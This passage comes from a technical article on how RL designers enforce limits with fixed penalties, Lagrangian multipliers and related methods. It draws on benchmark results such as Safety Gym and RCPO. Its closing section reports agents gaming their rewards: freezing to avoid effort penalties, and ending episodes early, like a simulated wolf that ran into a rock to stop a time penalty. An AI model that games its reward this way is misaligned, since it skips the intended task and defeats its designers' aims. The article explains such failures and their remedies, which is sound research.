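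Such lists are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random lists for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and nearly every environment had some lists that no reward could express. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm requires a complete description of the environment. Even if a list can be expressed by some reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

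Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a similar result for this kind of limit in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They rank policies that miss a threshold by how close they come to it, and rank those that meet it only by reward. No Markov reward reproduces this ranking, except in trivial cases such as when every policy meets the threshold or none does. The only rankings of this kind that a Markov reward can reproduce are weighted sums, which keep giving credit for savings after the limit has been met. With λ = 3, a cart that takes 160 steps and 50 units of fuel ranks above one that takes 150 steps and 70 units. With a cap of 80 units, the order reverses because both are within the cap and the second is faster.

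The result depends on requiring the reward to rank all the policies correctly. Skalse and Abate note that some reward can always make a single chosen policy optimal, provided the policy is not random and depends only on the current state. They prefer the stricter test because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) defends rewards by pointing out that goals with limits on averages can violate a standard condition of rational choice. It proves that a Markov reward with a suitable discount can represent someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One of these, independence, requires a person who prefers A to B to also prefer a fair coin toss between A and C to one between B and C, whatever C is.

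A cap of 80 units on average fuel use breaks this axiom. Half throttle takes 200 steps and uses 50 units. It is preferable to full throttle, which takes 100 steps but uses 100 units and so exceeds the cap. If a coin toss decides whether each option is replaced with a half-throttle trip, the first option is unchanged, but the second now averages 150 steps and 75 units. The second option is then preferable, because it is faster and within the cap.

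Whether this counts against the cap or the axiom depends on why the designer wants a cap. If all trips draw on one monthly fuel allowance, saving fuel on one trip leaves more for a faster one, and the reversal is reasonable. If the cap protects a motor that overheats on any hard trip, the reversal is a mistake, and the designer should have capped each trip instead of the average.

### Finding a coefficient by trial and error

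Even when a suitable coefficient exists, the designer cannot work it out before training. Ray and colleagues point out that a coefficient chosen for the behaviour it eventually produces also does nothing to keep violations within bounds during training, which matters for a robot that learns in the real world.

Ramirez and colleagues measured how much work the search takes on a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They wanted at most 50% of its weights to be active, and looked for a coefficient that brought the share within one percentage point of that limit. After trying both ends of a range, they repeatedly halved the remaining interval on a logarithmic scale.

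| Training run | Coefficient | Active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The effect of changing the coefficient is hard to predict. Raising it about 32-fold, from 0.001 to 0.032, cut the share of active weights by 16 percentage points, while raising it about 2.4-fold, from 0.178 to 0.422, cut the share by 15. But the result changes gradually, so this task has a coefficient that works.

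The example is weaker evidence than its seven runs suggest. Accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in every run, so a designer who only needed to stay below 50% could have stopped after the second run. Precision matters when overshooting the limit hurts performance, as it did in another experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, which required a classifier to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients. A coefficient of 1 gave an average probability of 54%, and the next, 2.15, gave 75%. The larger coefficient met the requirement with an accuracy of 74%, although 84% was achievable at the limit. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a coefficient in between.

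The search for penalty weights grows quickly with the number of requirements. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a video game agent. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried every combination of seven penalty weights for each requirement, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

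| Requirements | Training runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many reached the goal well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both and reached the goal well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and reached the goal well |

This is stronger evidence than the digit network result, because it comes from reinforcement learning and most of the failures were real. Its main weakness is the coarse grid. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search would help, but a designer with three requirements would still be adjusting three weights that affect one another.

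Some training methods also change the weights the designer sets. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for fine-tuning language models, samples several attempts at the same task. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose every attempt succeeds equally well and they differ only in how often they break a rule. Their total rewards then differ only because of the penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty coefficient λ, so values of 0.01 and 10 lead to the same update.

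Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the general rule that the effective weight on a cost is λ times that cost's standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the combined reward. The effective weight therefore changes from group to group, even when λ is fixed. They avoid this by normalising the reward and each cost separately before combining them. On a driving benchmark, all four of their fixed weightings scored lower than the starting model, including two they had tuned to that model's weaknesses.

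### Relaxing a requirement without saying so

In the example of a 10 km trip, a collision penalty of 11,200 corresponds to a maximum acceptable crash rate of about one per 112,000 km, the rate of a sober teenage driver. If an engineer lowers the penalty to 1,120 because the car drives too timidly, the maximum acceptable rate rises tenfold, to about one crash per 11,200 km. This looks like routine tuning, but the same change to a written limit would be much harder to overlook.

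Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that must produce no unsafe responses. Under a fixed penalty, it may end up producing a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, although nobody proposed that exchange. A stated limit also lets others check whether a system meets it. Girgis and colleagues set a target of 99% for keeping a simulated car within the drivable area, so readers can see that their best version fell short, at 93% on real scenes.

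This is a good argument for stating a limit, but a weaker one against training with a penalty. A company can train a policy with any coefficient, test it against a published limit and refuse to release it if it fails. Ramirez and colleagues accept that the level reached under a penalty can be measured. They object that the penalty provides no level to compare it with, but a separate acceptance test does. An engineer can also quietly relax a constraint. If the engineer stops counting collisions below 5 km/h, the stated limit stays the same but allows more collisions.

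### Where a penalty works as well or better

Ramirez and colleagues prove that in a convex problem, where performance loss and cost both curve upwards, a fixed penalty with the right coefficient gives the same solution as a stated limit. For example, if each unit of throttle earns 1 point, a squared penalty on throttle with λ = 2 has the same effect as a limit of 0.25, but that coefficient no longer matches the limit if each unit earns 2 points.

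Other quantities have no natural limit. A robot that moves a little less smoothly is a little worse, and no level of jerkiness separates acceptable from unacceptable movement. A limit would also give the robot no reason to move more smoothly once the robot met it. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences like this one. On that basis, most of the penalties on effort and abrupt movement described earlier are reasonable, but collisions need a stated limit.

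Another objection is that a constraint still requires someone to define the cost. If the definition leaves out a kind of harm, the agent may cause that harm even while keeping strictly to the limit. Ray and colleagues reply that it helps to separate what an agent should do from what it must not do. When a robot switches to assembling a different product, its old reward has little bearing on the new task, but a cost for hitting people still applies. Methods that learn rewards from human judgements can learn costs in the same way. Ray and colleagues conjecture that this would make learning easier and safety more reliable.

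The limit can also be hard to choose. Roy and colleagues cite researchers who first had to train an agent without constraints to see what range of costs was realistic. They recommend costs that are 1 when a given event happens and 0 otherwise, because the limit is then a frequency, such as 1% of steps in lava, which a designer can judge without a trial run.

### Why a finite penalty can still rule out failure

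These counterexamples do not contradict the proof by Massiani and colleagues that a finite penalty is enough to keep an agent out of failure states, because that proof concerns a limit of zero. A fixed penalty also works in the counterexamples when their limit is zero. If sin x must be zero, the best permitted angle is 0°, and every c above 1 gives it. If Szepesvári's agent must never move right, every λ above 1 gives the wanted policy. A limit of zero is at the end of the trade-off, so a coefficient larger than necessary does not change the best policy. With a positive budget, the wanted policy is partway along the trade-off, and a coefficient can miss it by being too large as well as too small.

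The distinction matters when chance alone can cause failure. In the earlier gusty-weather example, the fast route has a 2% chance of going over the cliff and the slow route has a 1% chance. The best policy switches from the fast route to the slow one at a penalty of 1,000. If the designer accepts a 1.5% chance, the best permitted policy takes each route half the time, but no penalty makes that policy the only best one.

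A designer can sometimes turn a positive budget into a limit of zero. If the cart may use 80 units of fuel per trip, the designer can add the fuel used so far to the state and treat going over 80 as a failure. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) takes this approach. The size of the penalty varies between methods. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that sets the reward to minus infinity once the budget is gone. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another that subtracts a multiple of the whole accumulated cost at the step where the total passes the limit. This sudden jump in reward is harder to capture in the agent's value estimates.

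The same change solves the two-room problem. If the state records whether the motor has already run at full power, the designer can subtract 1 for a second burst and nothing otherwise. The three acceptable policies then score 0, and the unacceptable one scores −1. The impossibility results hold only for rewards that use the original state.

When the limit is on an average, the penalty can apply only to the excess over that limit. Szepesvári's requirement is equivalent to an average of at most 0.25 moves per episode. Each move earns 1 point, so a penalty of more than 1 point per move above that average makes 0.25 the best level, and the agent stays on the left with probability 2/3. Squaring the excess leaves some overshoot, as it does for a soft limit on throttle, and with a coefficient of 10 the average is 0.30 moves. The average depends on the whole policy, so neither penalty can be part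 of the reward for a single step, and the training algorithm has to estimate the average during training. The coefficient can stay fixed in all these methods, but the designer has to write the limit into the penalty.

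## How can training adjust a penalty to meet a stated limit?

The usual way to train towards a stated limit is to change the penalty coefficient during training. The designer supplies the limit, and the algorithm raises the coefficient while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it while the agent is below the limit. This is the Lagrangian method, and the coefficient λ is the Lagrange multiplier.

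### The update, step by step

Let d be the cost budget. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Train the policy for a while on the penalised reward r − λc.
2. Measure the average cost per episode, C.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(C − d)).

The step size η (eta) sets how quickly λ reacts. The maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for incurring costs. Training usually starts at λ = 0. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the special case η = 0, in which λ keeps its starting value.

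Suppose the cart can use any throttle and has a budget of 80 units of fuel per trip. If it trained for long enough at a given λ, it would use 100 − 20λ units, so λ = 1 would meet the budget exactly. But each round of training is short and closes only half the gap between the cart's current fuel use and 100 − 20λ. The table shows the update with η = 0.05, and then a damped version explained below.

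| Round | Fuel, basic update | λ afterwards | Fuel, damped update | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 1.50 | 80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 80 | 1.50 | 80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 75 | 1.25 | 80 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 75 | 1.00 | 80 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 77.5 | 0.88 | 80 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 80 | 0.88 | 80 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 81.3 | 0.94 | 80 | 1.00 |

Under the basic update, λ reaches the right value after one round, but the cart has not yet adjusted to it. Fuel use is still too high in round 2, so λ rises to 1.5. By round 3 the cart is exactly on budget, but λ is too large, so the cart goes on to use less fuel than the budget allows and is slower than necessary. λ then falls below 1, and by round 8 the cart is over budget again. The swings die out in this example, but with a step size above 0.3 they never would.

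When the limit is zero, λ can never fall, because the measured cost can't be below zero. If a finite penalty is enough to rule out failure, as Massiani and colleagues proved for predictable systems, λ rises until the penalty is large enough and then stops, so the designer never has to calculate the threshold. If no policy can meet the limit, λ grows forever. Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating such growth as a warning that the limit may be impossible to meet.

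### Damping the swings

The basic update overshoots because λ is a running total of all past excesses, multiplied by η. The total stays high after the excess itself has gone. Control engineers call this integral control, and their standard remedy is to add a term proportional to the current excess:

λ = max(0, η × (sum of all excesses so far) + K × (current excess)).

This is proportional-integral (PI) control. The damped columns of the table use K = 0.05. In round 1 the excess is 20, so each term contributes 1 and λ is 2, which reduces fuel use to 80. The excess is then zero, so the proportional term is also zero and λ drops to 1. These settings suit the example unusually well, and a K that is too large would itself cause swings. In 2020, Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel proposed a version for reinforcement learning that also has a derivative term, which responds to how fast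 the cost is changing. Control engineers call the three-term version PID.

Damping can also find solutions that no fixed coefficient reaches. One is the best permitted angle, 30°, in the earlier problem of minimising cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. Ramirez and colleagues found that the basic update fails here too. Depending on the limit, the angle either oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at 0° or 90°. With PI control it reached the right angle at every limit they tested. The proportional term has the same effect as adding a squared penalty on the distance from the limit. Once λ has reached its correct value of 0.58, training then minimises

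cos x + 0.58 (sin x − 0.5) + (ρ/2)(sin x − 0.5)².

Once ρ is above about 1.5, the squared term bends the curve enough to create a dip at 30°, where the angle can settle.

Damping cannot make training settle at the limit if no available policy meets it exactly. Suppose the cart has only its two original policies, full throttle (100 units) and half throttle (50 units), and switches from full to half when λ rises past 2. With a budget of 80 units and η = 0.03, each round at full throttle raises λ by 0.6 and each round at half throttle lowers it by 0.9. After a few rounds the cart repeats a cycle of full, half, full, full, half. Average fuel use over the cycle is exactly 80 units, but no single round uses 80. A designer who keeps only the last policy gets a cart that uses either 100 units or 50. Keeping both policies allows the 60–40 mixture described earlier.

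### Choosing a step size instead of a coefficient

With the Lagrangian method, the designer chooses a step size, η, instead of the penalty coefficient, λ. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this is an improvement, because a poorly chosen step size can make the solution worse but doesn't change the problem being solved, as a poorly chosen coefficient does.

They tested this on the classifier that had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. None of their 20 fixed coefficients had come within a percentage point of that target. They reused the same values, zero and 19 others from 0.0001 to 100, as step sizes. The 15 step sizes from 0.00215 to 100 all came within a percentage point of the target, with an accuracy of 84%. The other five missed it because λ never changed with a step size of zero, and with the next four it grew too slowly to reach its final value within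 10,000 training steps. Adjusting λ added about 5% to the running time.

In the successful runs, λ ended between 1.83 and 1.86. The search over fixed coefficients had skipped this range, but the adaptive method reached it in a single run.

The test was also easy for the method because the classifier was linear, it had 400 training examples, and the algorithm could calculate the average probability exactly at every step. A reinforcement learning agent has to estimate its cost from a limited number of episodes, so changes in λ partly reflect noise. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, a set of safe-learning algorithms for driving, found that Lagrangian methods were sensitive to the step size and that larger values could sharply degrade performance.

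### A torque limit on six simulated robots

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO), applied the update to robots whose motors wear out sooner under high torque. RCPO is for limits that are not discounted sums, such as average torque or the probability of a crash. Many learning algorithms use a critic, a network that estimates future reward, to guide the policy, and a critic needs a quantity that adds up step by step. RCPO therefore trains the critic on the discounted sum of r − λc, but adjusts λ by comparing the actual average with the limit.

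Tessler and colleagues proved that RCPO converges to a policy within the limit, assuming that λ changes much more slowly than the policy and that every policy at which the discounted penalty reaches a local minimum satisfies the limit. They did not prove that it converges to the best such policy.

In the experiment, average torque had to stay below 25%. The fixed-penalty baselines used λ = 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table gives the reward, with average torque in brackets.

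| Robot | No penalty | Best fixed λ within the limit | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94 (30.4%) | 12 (2.4%) | 73 (24.0%) |
| Walker | 3,364 (24.6%) | 3,364 (24.6%) | 592 (25.2%) |
| Hopper | 2,611 (31.5%) | 866 (15.7%) | 1,139 (26.0%) |
| Humanoid | 617 (28.6%) | None | 606 (24.3%) |
| Half-cheetah | 2,990 (37.8%) | −0.4 (13.9%) | 1,547 (26.7%) |
| Ant | 1,313 (36.7%) | 1,012 (16.6%) | 1,032 (15.2%) |

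RCPO did best on the swimmer and the humanoid. On the swimmer, it earned six times the reward of the only fixed coefficient that met the limit, and on the humanoid, no fixed coefficient met it. Three of RCPO's six policies ended slightly over the 25% limit. On the walker, it did much worse than training with no penalty, which already met the limit, so the ideal coefficient was zero. On the ant, it used only three fifths of the torque it was allowed.

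The baselines were also weak because they skipped the intermediate penalty weights that a designer tuning by hand would have tried. The weights jump from 0.00001 to 0.1, a factor of 10,000, and on the half-cheetah the reward falls from 2,462 to below zero between those two values.

A designer who used a fixed λ would have to repeat the tuning for each implementation. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reproduced the half-cheetah experiment with different software. In the reproduction, a fixed λ of 1 produced a reward of about 1,500 at 39% torque, whereas in the original, a λ of 0.1 had stopped the robot from earning any reward. The adaptive version gave results comparable to the original's, but only when λ changed faster than the policy, which breaks a condition of the convergence proof.

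### Safety Gym in 2019

In 2019, Ray and colleagues published the first large comparison of such methods, using their benchmark, Safety Gym. Each of its 18 tasks combines one of three robots (a simple one that turns and drives, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged "Doggo") with one of three jobs (reaching a goal, pressing a button or pushing a box) and one of two densities of hazards. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

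They added the Lagrangian update to two standard learning algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). They compared both with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a new coefficient at each update instead of carrying λ over from the previous one. CPO bases this coefficient on an approximation of how a small change in the policy will affect the cost.

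The figures below are averages over all 18 tasks, as a share of the figure for PPO with no limit. "Excess" is how far the final cost exceeds 25.

| Method | Final reward | Final excess | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods kept roughly to the limit, but CPO did not. CPO's failure contradicted the original CPO paper, whose lead author, Achiam, was also an author of the benchmark. Ray and colleagues attribute the failure to errors in CPO's approximation, and infer that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. The Lagrangian methods gave up most of the reward to stay near the limit. With Doggo, which has to learn to walk as well as to avoid hazards, they earned 5% or less of what unconstrained PPO did.

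### Corrections scaled to how the cost responds

Later work has narrowed the gap between these methods. *CSPO* (Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, 2026) tries to correct violations faster than λ alone can. The Lagrangian update changes the policy most where the cost is most sensitive to the policy's parameters, even though the smallest change is needed there. Suppose the cost is 5 over the limit, and moving the parameters by one unit changes the cost by 10 in one region and by 1 in another. The limit is 0.5 units away in the first region and 5 units away in the second. For the same λ, however, a training step lowers the cost 100 times as much in the first region, because the step is 10 times as large and so is the effect of each unit.

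CSPO replaces λ with

λ + α × (excess cost) / s²,

where s is the sensitivity, 10 or 1 in the example, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by s² cancels the difference, so the added term aims to remove the same fraction α of the excess in both regions. The term is zero whenever the policy is within the limit, and so the solutions of the constrained problem stay the same.

*CSPO* compares 12 methods on Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, again with a limit of 25. These are the final rewards on the four navigation tasks, with the cost in brackets.

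| Task | PPO with Lagrangian | PPO with PID | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 21.78 (22.0) | 6.36 (25.1) | 22.58 (26.9) | 23.79 (23.7) |
| Point robot, button | 9.05 (24.1) | 1.39 (24.0) | 7.02 (25.0) | 10.15 (24.4) |
| Car, goal | 27.70 (26.8) | 6.23 (24.6) | 26.67 (27.4) | 27.11 (24.0) |
| Car, button | 0.52 (25.8) | −1.36 (32.7) | 0.85 (33.3) | 0.70 (23.4) |

CSPO is the only one of the four that stays within the limit on every task. With the point robot, it earns 9% and 12% more reward than the plain Lagrangian method, but these gains are within the uncertainty of five training runs. CPO still exceeds the limit on three tasks, though by less than 3 on two of them, and its cost stays below 20 on the benchmark's ant and humanoid. This makes its failure in 2019 look less like a general weakness. The Lagrangian method also fails on some tasks, such as the swimmer,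 where its cost is 30.5.

Damping can also reduce reward, as it did on the navigation tasks, where PID control earned far less than the basic update. On the half-cheetah, where the task is to run without exceeding a speed limit, PID control earned 2,798 within the limit, compared with 1,841 for the basic update and 2,008 for CSPO. None of the methods compared was best on every task. CSPO also adds a setting, α, which the experiments fixed at 0.85 for the running robots and 0.3 for navigation. It depends on an accurate estimate of the sensitivity, which is hard to get when costs are rare.

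### Keeping the coefficient fixed and penalising only the excess

Some of these difficulties disappear if λ doesn't move at all. An exact penalty on the excess allows this. Zhang and colleagues built such a penalty into an algorithm for driving. A critic estimates the future cost Q_c of each action, and the policy is trained to maximise

Q − κ max(0, Q_c − ε),

where Q is the estimated future reward, ε the limit and κ (kappa) a fixed coefficient. In theory κ only has to be at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier at the solution. They used κ = 5 and found that larger values gave almost identical learning curves, while values that were too small could leave the cost too high.

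Zhang and colleagues compared the exact penalty with an ordinary Lagrangian method on two simulated tasks. In the first, a car earned reward for driving forward but had to stay below 1.5 metres per second. The car earned a reward of 685 with the exact penalty and 566 with the Lagrangian method, and the exact penalty reduced steps over the speed limit from 7.3 to 5.4 per episode. In the second, a car had to reach its destination in dense traffic. The success rates were about the same (73% and 74%), but the exact penalty reduced unsafe steps from 9.2 to 4.3 per episode.

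Part of this improvement comes from a stricter limit, because the exact penalty applied to the expected cost from each state, whereas the Lagrangian method limited only the average. A third method is a fairer comparison because it also applies the stricter limit, by learning a separate multiplier for every state. The exact penalty did better than this method on the speed task. In traffic, the separate multipliers led to fewer unsafe steps (3.3) but also fewer successful trips (68%). The aim on both tasks was to have no unsafe steps, which none of the methods achieved.

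### A penalty that builds up before the limit

Under an exact penalty, the penalty per extra unit of cost jumps from zero to κ at the limit. In 2025, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this jump makes training unstable near the limit. Their algorithm, IP3O, smooths it out. If x is the cost minus the limit, the penalty is

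- κx when x is zero or more, and
- κα(e^(x/α) − 1) when x is negative.

Inside the limit, the second expression is negative, so it gives the agent a small bonus for staying safe. The bonus levels off at κα, so extra caution eventually adds almost nothing. The penalty per extra unit of cost is κe^(x/α), which rises smoothly to κ at the limit. With α = 0.5, it is 14% of κ when the cost is one unit below the limit and 37% when the cost is half a unit below.

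This smooth penalty can make the agent stop short of the limit and lose some reward. If an extra unit of cost earns the agent b points, with b less than κ, the agent stops where κe^(x/α) = b, which is α ln(κ/b) below the limit. For κ = 2b, this margin is 0.35 units of cost with α = 0.5 and 0.07 with α = 0.1. A larger α therefore leaves a slightly wider margin but gives up slightly more reward.

The experiments fit this pattern. On simulated running robots with a cost limit of 25, α = 0.5 kept the cost within the limit at a reasonable reward, α = 0.1 earned more reward but often exceeded the limit, and values above 0.5 improved safety little further. Hazra and colleagues report that IP3O had the smallest violations overall on two of three groups of tasks, compared with methods including Lagrangian, PID and CPO. On the third, the Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, they used α = 0.1, and IP3O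 was slightly behind the best method. The designer still has to choose both κ and α.

### Adding the cost spent so far to the state

With all of these methods, the agent can't observe how much of its budget it has used. A cart that has used 70 of its 80 units should drive more gently than one that has used 20. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* adds the running total of costs to the state so that the agent can adjust in this way. The reward is unchanged while the total is within the budget. When the total first exceeds the budget, the agent loses λ times the whole cost so far, and after that it loses λ times each further cost. The method divides each penalty by the discount factor for that step, so a late violation counts as much as an early one. At step 500 with γ = 0.99, this multiplies the penalty by about 152.

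The designer can calculate a sufficient λ from the frequency of violations that is acceptable. Suppose the cart's fastest policy takes 100 steps, its fastest policy within the budget takes 200, and each step loses 1 point. Breaking the budget can then gain at most 100 points on average. With λ = 25, every trip over the budget loses at least 25 × 80 = 2,000 points, so the best policy goes over on at most 5% of trips. The general condition is

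λ ≥ (gain from ignoring the budget) / (accepted frequency × budget).

A Lagrangian method with an average budget can't give this kind of guarantee about individual trips. But the guarantee applies to the best policy, and the calculation requires two returns that the designer rarely knows in advance. In practice, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* starts with a high λ and lowers it by 5% whenever every recent episode has stayed within the budget, down to a set minimum. The starting value and the minimum may need tuning for each task.

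One test used a grid of 64 cells with pits, where each pit added between 1 and 1.5 to a total that had to average no more than 2. Two algorithms with the added state met this limit after about 1,000 episodes. Of two earlier methods for constrained problems, one earned more reward but went far over the limit, and the other was slower and also failed to meet it. The test did not include a Lagrangian method, so it does not show how much the added state improves on one.

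### Violations during training and on new cases

None of these methods keeps an agent within its limit while it is still learning. If the multiplier λ starts at zero, violations carry no penalty at first, and later corrections come only after the algorithm has measured a violation. Starting with a high λ would prevent some early violations, but the designer would have to guess the value. In Safety Gym, the Lagrangian methods finished with 2% to 3% of unconstrained PPO's excess cost, but over the whole of training they incurred about a quarter of PPO's cost per step. Ray and colleagues observe that algorithms that learn only from fresh experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. They consider algorithms that reuse old experience, or that learn a model of the environment, more promising.

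Measures of safety during training can hide these violations. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the average cost per step over all of training, but acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can score the same as a steady one. *CSPO* instead counts how often the cost is over the limit and how many rounds the agent takes to recover. That count leaves out the first 30% of training, when a robot learning in the real world would probably do the most damage.

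A policy that meets its limit in training may also break it later. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of constrained training, but reply that limits enforced through fixed penalties need not carry over any better. Training on random layouts helps because the agent has to meet the limit on average across them, but they include only the kinds of layout the designer thought to generate. Ray and colleagues suggest training an agent among sparse hazards and then moving it to dense ones to see how quickly it adapts. Once training stops, λ has no further effect. A cart that learned to use 80 units of fuel on one hill may use 100 on a steeper one, and nothing will correct it unless someone measures its fuel use there and resumes training.

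## Why do penalised agents sometimes stop acting or end the episode early?

An agent can avoid penalties without doing its task. If it loses points only for acting, it can stop acting. If it loses points at every step, it can end the episode early, for instance by crashing. Raising the penalty coefficient on effort or time strengthens the incentive to do either.

### When doing nothing costs nothing

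The cart in the valley can learn to stand still even though climbing the hill is its best policy. A full-throttle climb of 100 steps earns 100 points and loses 10 for effort. An untrained agent that picks its throttle uniformly at random from the whole range loses about 0.033 points per step, because a² averages one third, or about 33 points over a 999-step episode. Until the agent reaches the top, it can learn only that smaller actions lose fewer points, with a score of 0 if it never uses the throttle.

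Penalised agents can fall into the inaction trap, in which they learn that doing nothing incurs the smallest penalty. The trap becomes harder to escape as the agent learns. Random throttle over half the range incurs a penalty of only about 8 points per episode, but it also makes the cart less likely to rock high enough to reach the top. With the full range, the agent would have to succeed in about a third of its episodes to score better than it would by standing still.

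Inaction can also be the best policy under a given reward. Even the gentle climb from the earlier example uses 50 units of fuel, so if the penalty were more than 2 points per unit, the climb would lose more than the 100 points it earns. The designer would then have to lower the coefficient or raise the reward for reaching the top, because better exploration would not help.

### Rare rewards and a penalty on effort

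Seyde and colleagues produced this failure in three simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking on two legs, and running on four. Each task had a version with frequent rewards, one with rare rewards, and one with rare rewards and a penalty on effort. In the walking and running tasks, they made rewards rare by removing any reward below 0.5 per step and rescaling the rest. The penalty was half the average squared action across the robot's controls.

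One experiment compared ordinary controllers with two restricted kinds, one that could use only the actions −1, 0 and 1, and an endpoint-only kind that could use only −1 and 1. All three did about equally well when rewards were frequent. With rare rewards and no penalty, they ended at similar levels on the cart-pole and two-legged tasks, where the endpoint-only controllers learned fastest. Once the penalty applied, the ordinary controllers and those with a zero option settled at a return of zero, while the endpoint-only controllers still solved the tasks.

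An endpoint-only controller avoids this problem because it cannot reduce the penalty. Every squared action is 1, so it loses 0.5 at every step, or 500 points over a 1,000-step episode. Subtracting the same amount from every policy's return does not change how the policies rank, so the controller explores as if there were no penalty. This is a poor reason to use such controllers on real machines, since the penalty does not make them gentler.

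A simpler test, with a point moving on a plane, shows the effect on exploration directly. With no rewards, the endpoint-only controller covered the largest area, and a squared penalty widened the gap because the other two controllers moved less. When the plane contained rewards of different sizes, extreme actions helped the controller leave a small reward and find a larger one, but made it harder to stay there.

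A designer who wants gentle actions can add the effort penalty after the agent has found the reward, much as some designers raise a collision penalty gradually. Demonstrations of the task can also help the agent find the reward.

### When ending the episode stops the penalties

Suppose a robot loses 0.1 points at every step, an episode lasts up to 200 steps, and falling over ends it with a penalty of 10 points. A robot that cannot yet do its task loses 20 points by trying for all 200 steps, but only 10 by falling over at once. Falling loses fewer points than continuing whenever more than 100 steps remain.

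A reward for finishing the task helps only if the robot is already likely enough to earn it. If the robot gets 30 points for finishing on the last step, trying scores better than falling only when it finishes the task in more than a third of its episodes. When it finishes less often, falling scores better, so the penalty meant to make the robot hurry trains it to fall.

ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* describes a simulated hunt in which a wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock, and lost 0.1 for every second the hunt lasted. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep. They had learned to run into a rock, which killed them and stopped the time penalty.

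The penalty for hitting the rock equals the penalty for 10 seconds of chasing. If a chase lasts 20 seconds, hunting scores better on average than hitting the rock when the wolf catches a sheep in more than one chase in ten. A reasonably skilled wolf would presumably have managed that, so the rock was attractive mainly because the wolves had not yet learned to hunt. Once they preferred the rock, they also practised hunting less.

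### A final penalty as bad as the worst continuation

The designer can remove the incentive to end the episode by making the final penalty at least as bad as anything that could follow if the episode continued. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (Traue, Book et al., 2019) describes a simulator that uses such a penalty. The agent has to keep a quantity such as the motor's speed close to a target, and its reward at each step is minus the error, between −1 and 0. Exceeding a safety limit, for example on current, ends the episode, as it would stop a real motor. Without this penalty, an agent that tracks the target badly could therefore get a higher total reward by exceeding the limit.

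Their remedy is a final reward of

−1/(1 − γ),

which is the discounted total of receiving the worst reward, −1, at every step forever. With γ = 0.99 it is −100. The same calculation applies to the falling robot. A loss of 0.1 per step forever has a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so a penalty of 10 is just large enough when γ is 0.99. Trying for 200 steps then totals −8.7, which is better than −10 for falling. Without discounting, the same penalty was only half as large as it needed to be.

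The remedy works only if the formula uses the agent's own discount factor. Suppose the designer calculates the penalty with γ = 0.99 but trains the agent with γ = 0.999. If the agent loses 0.2 per step, continuing forever gives a discounted total of −200, so the agent again does better by ending the episode at −100.

The formula also assumes the agent can still avoid the violation. If a violation is unavoidable but 100 steps away, the lemma by Thomas and colleagues requires a penalty of 273 instead of 100 when γ is 0.99.

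Traue and colleagues also offer a version that adds 1 to every reward, so that rewards lie between 0 and 1. A final reward of zero is then enough, because the agent can never do worse by continuing. This suits a motor that has to follow a target indefinitely, but in a task that ends in success it would reward the agent for delaying. If the cart earned an extra point at every step, waiting in the valley for 999 steps would earn far more than the 100 points for reaching the top.

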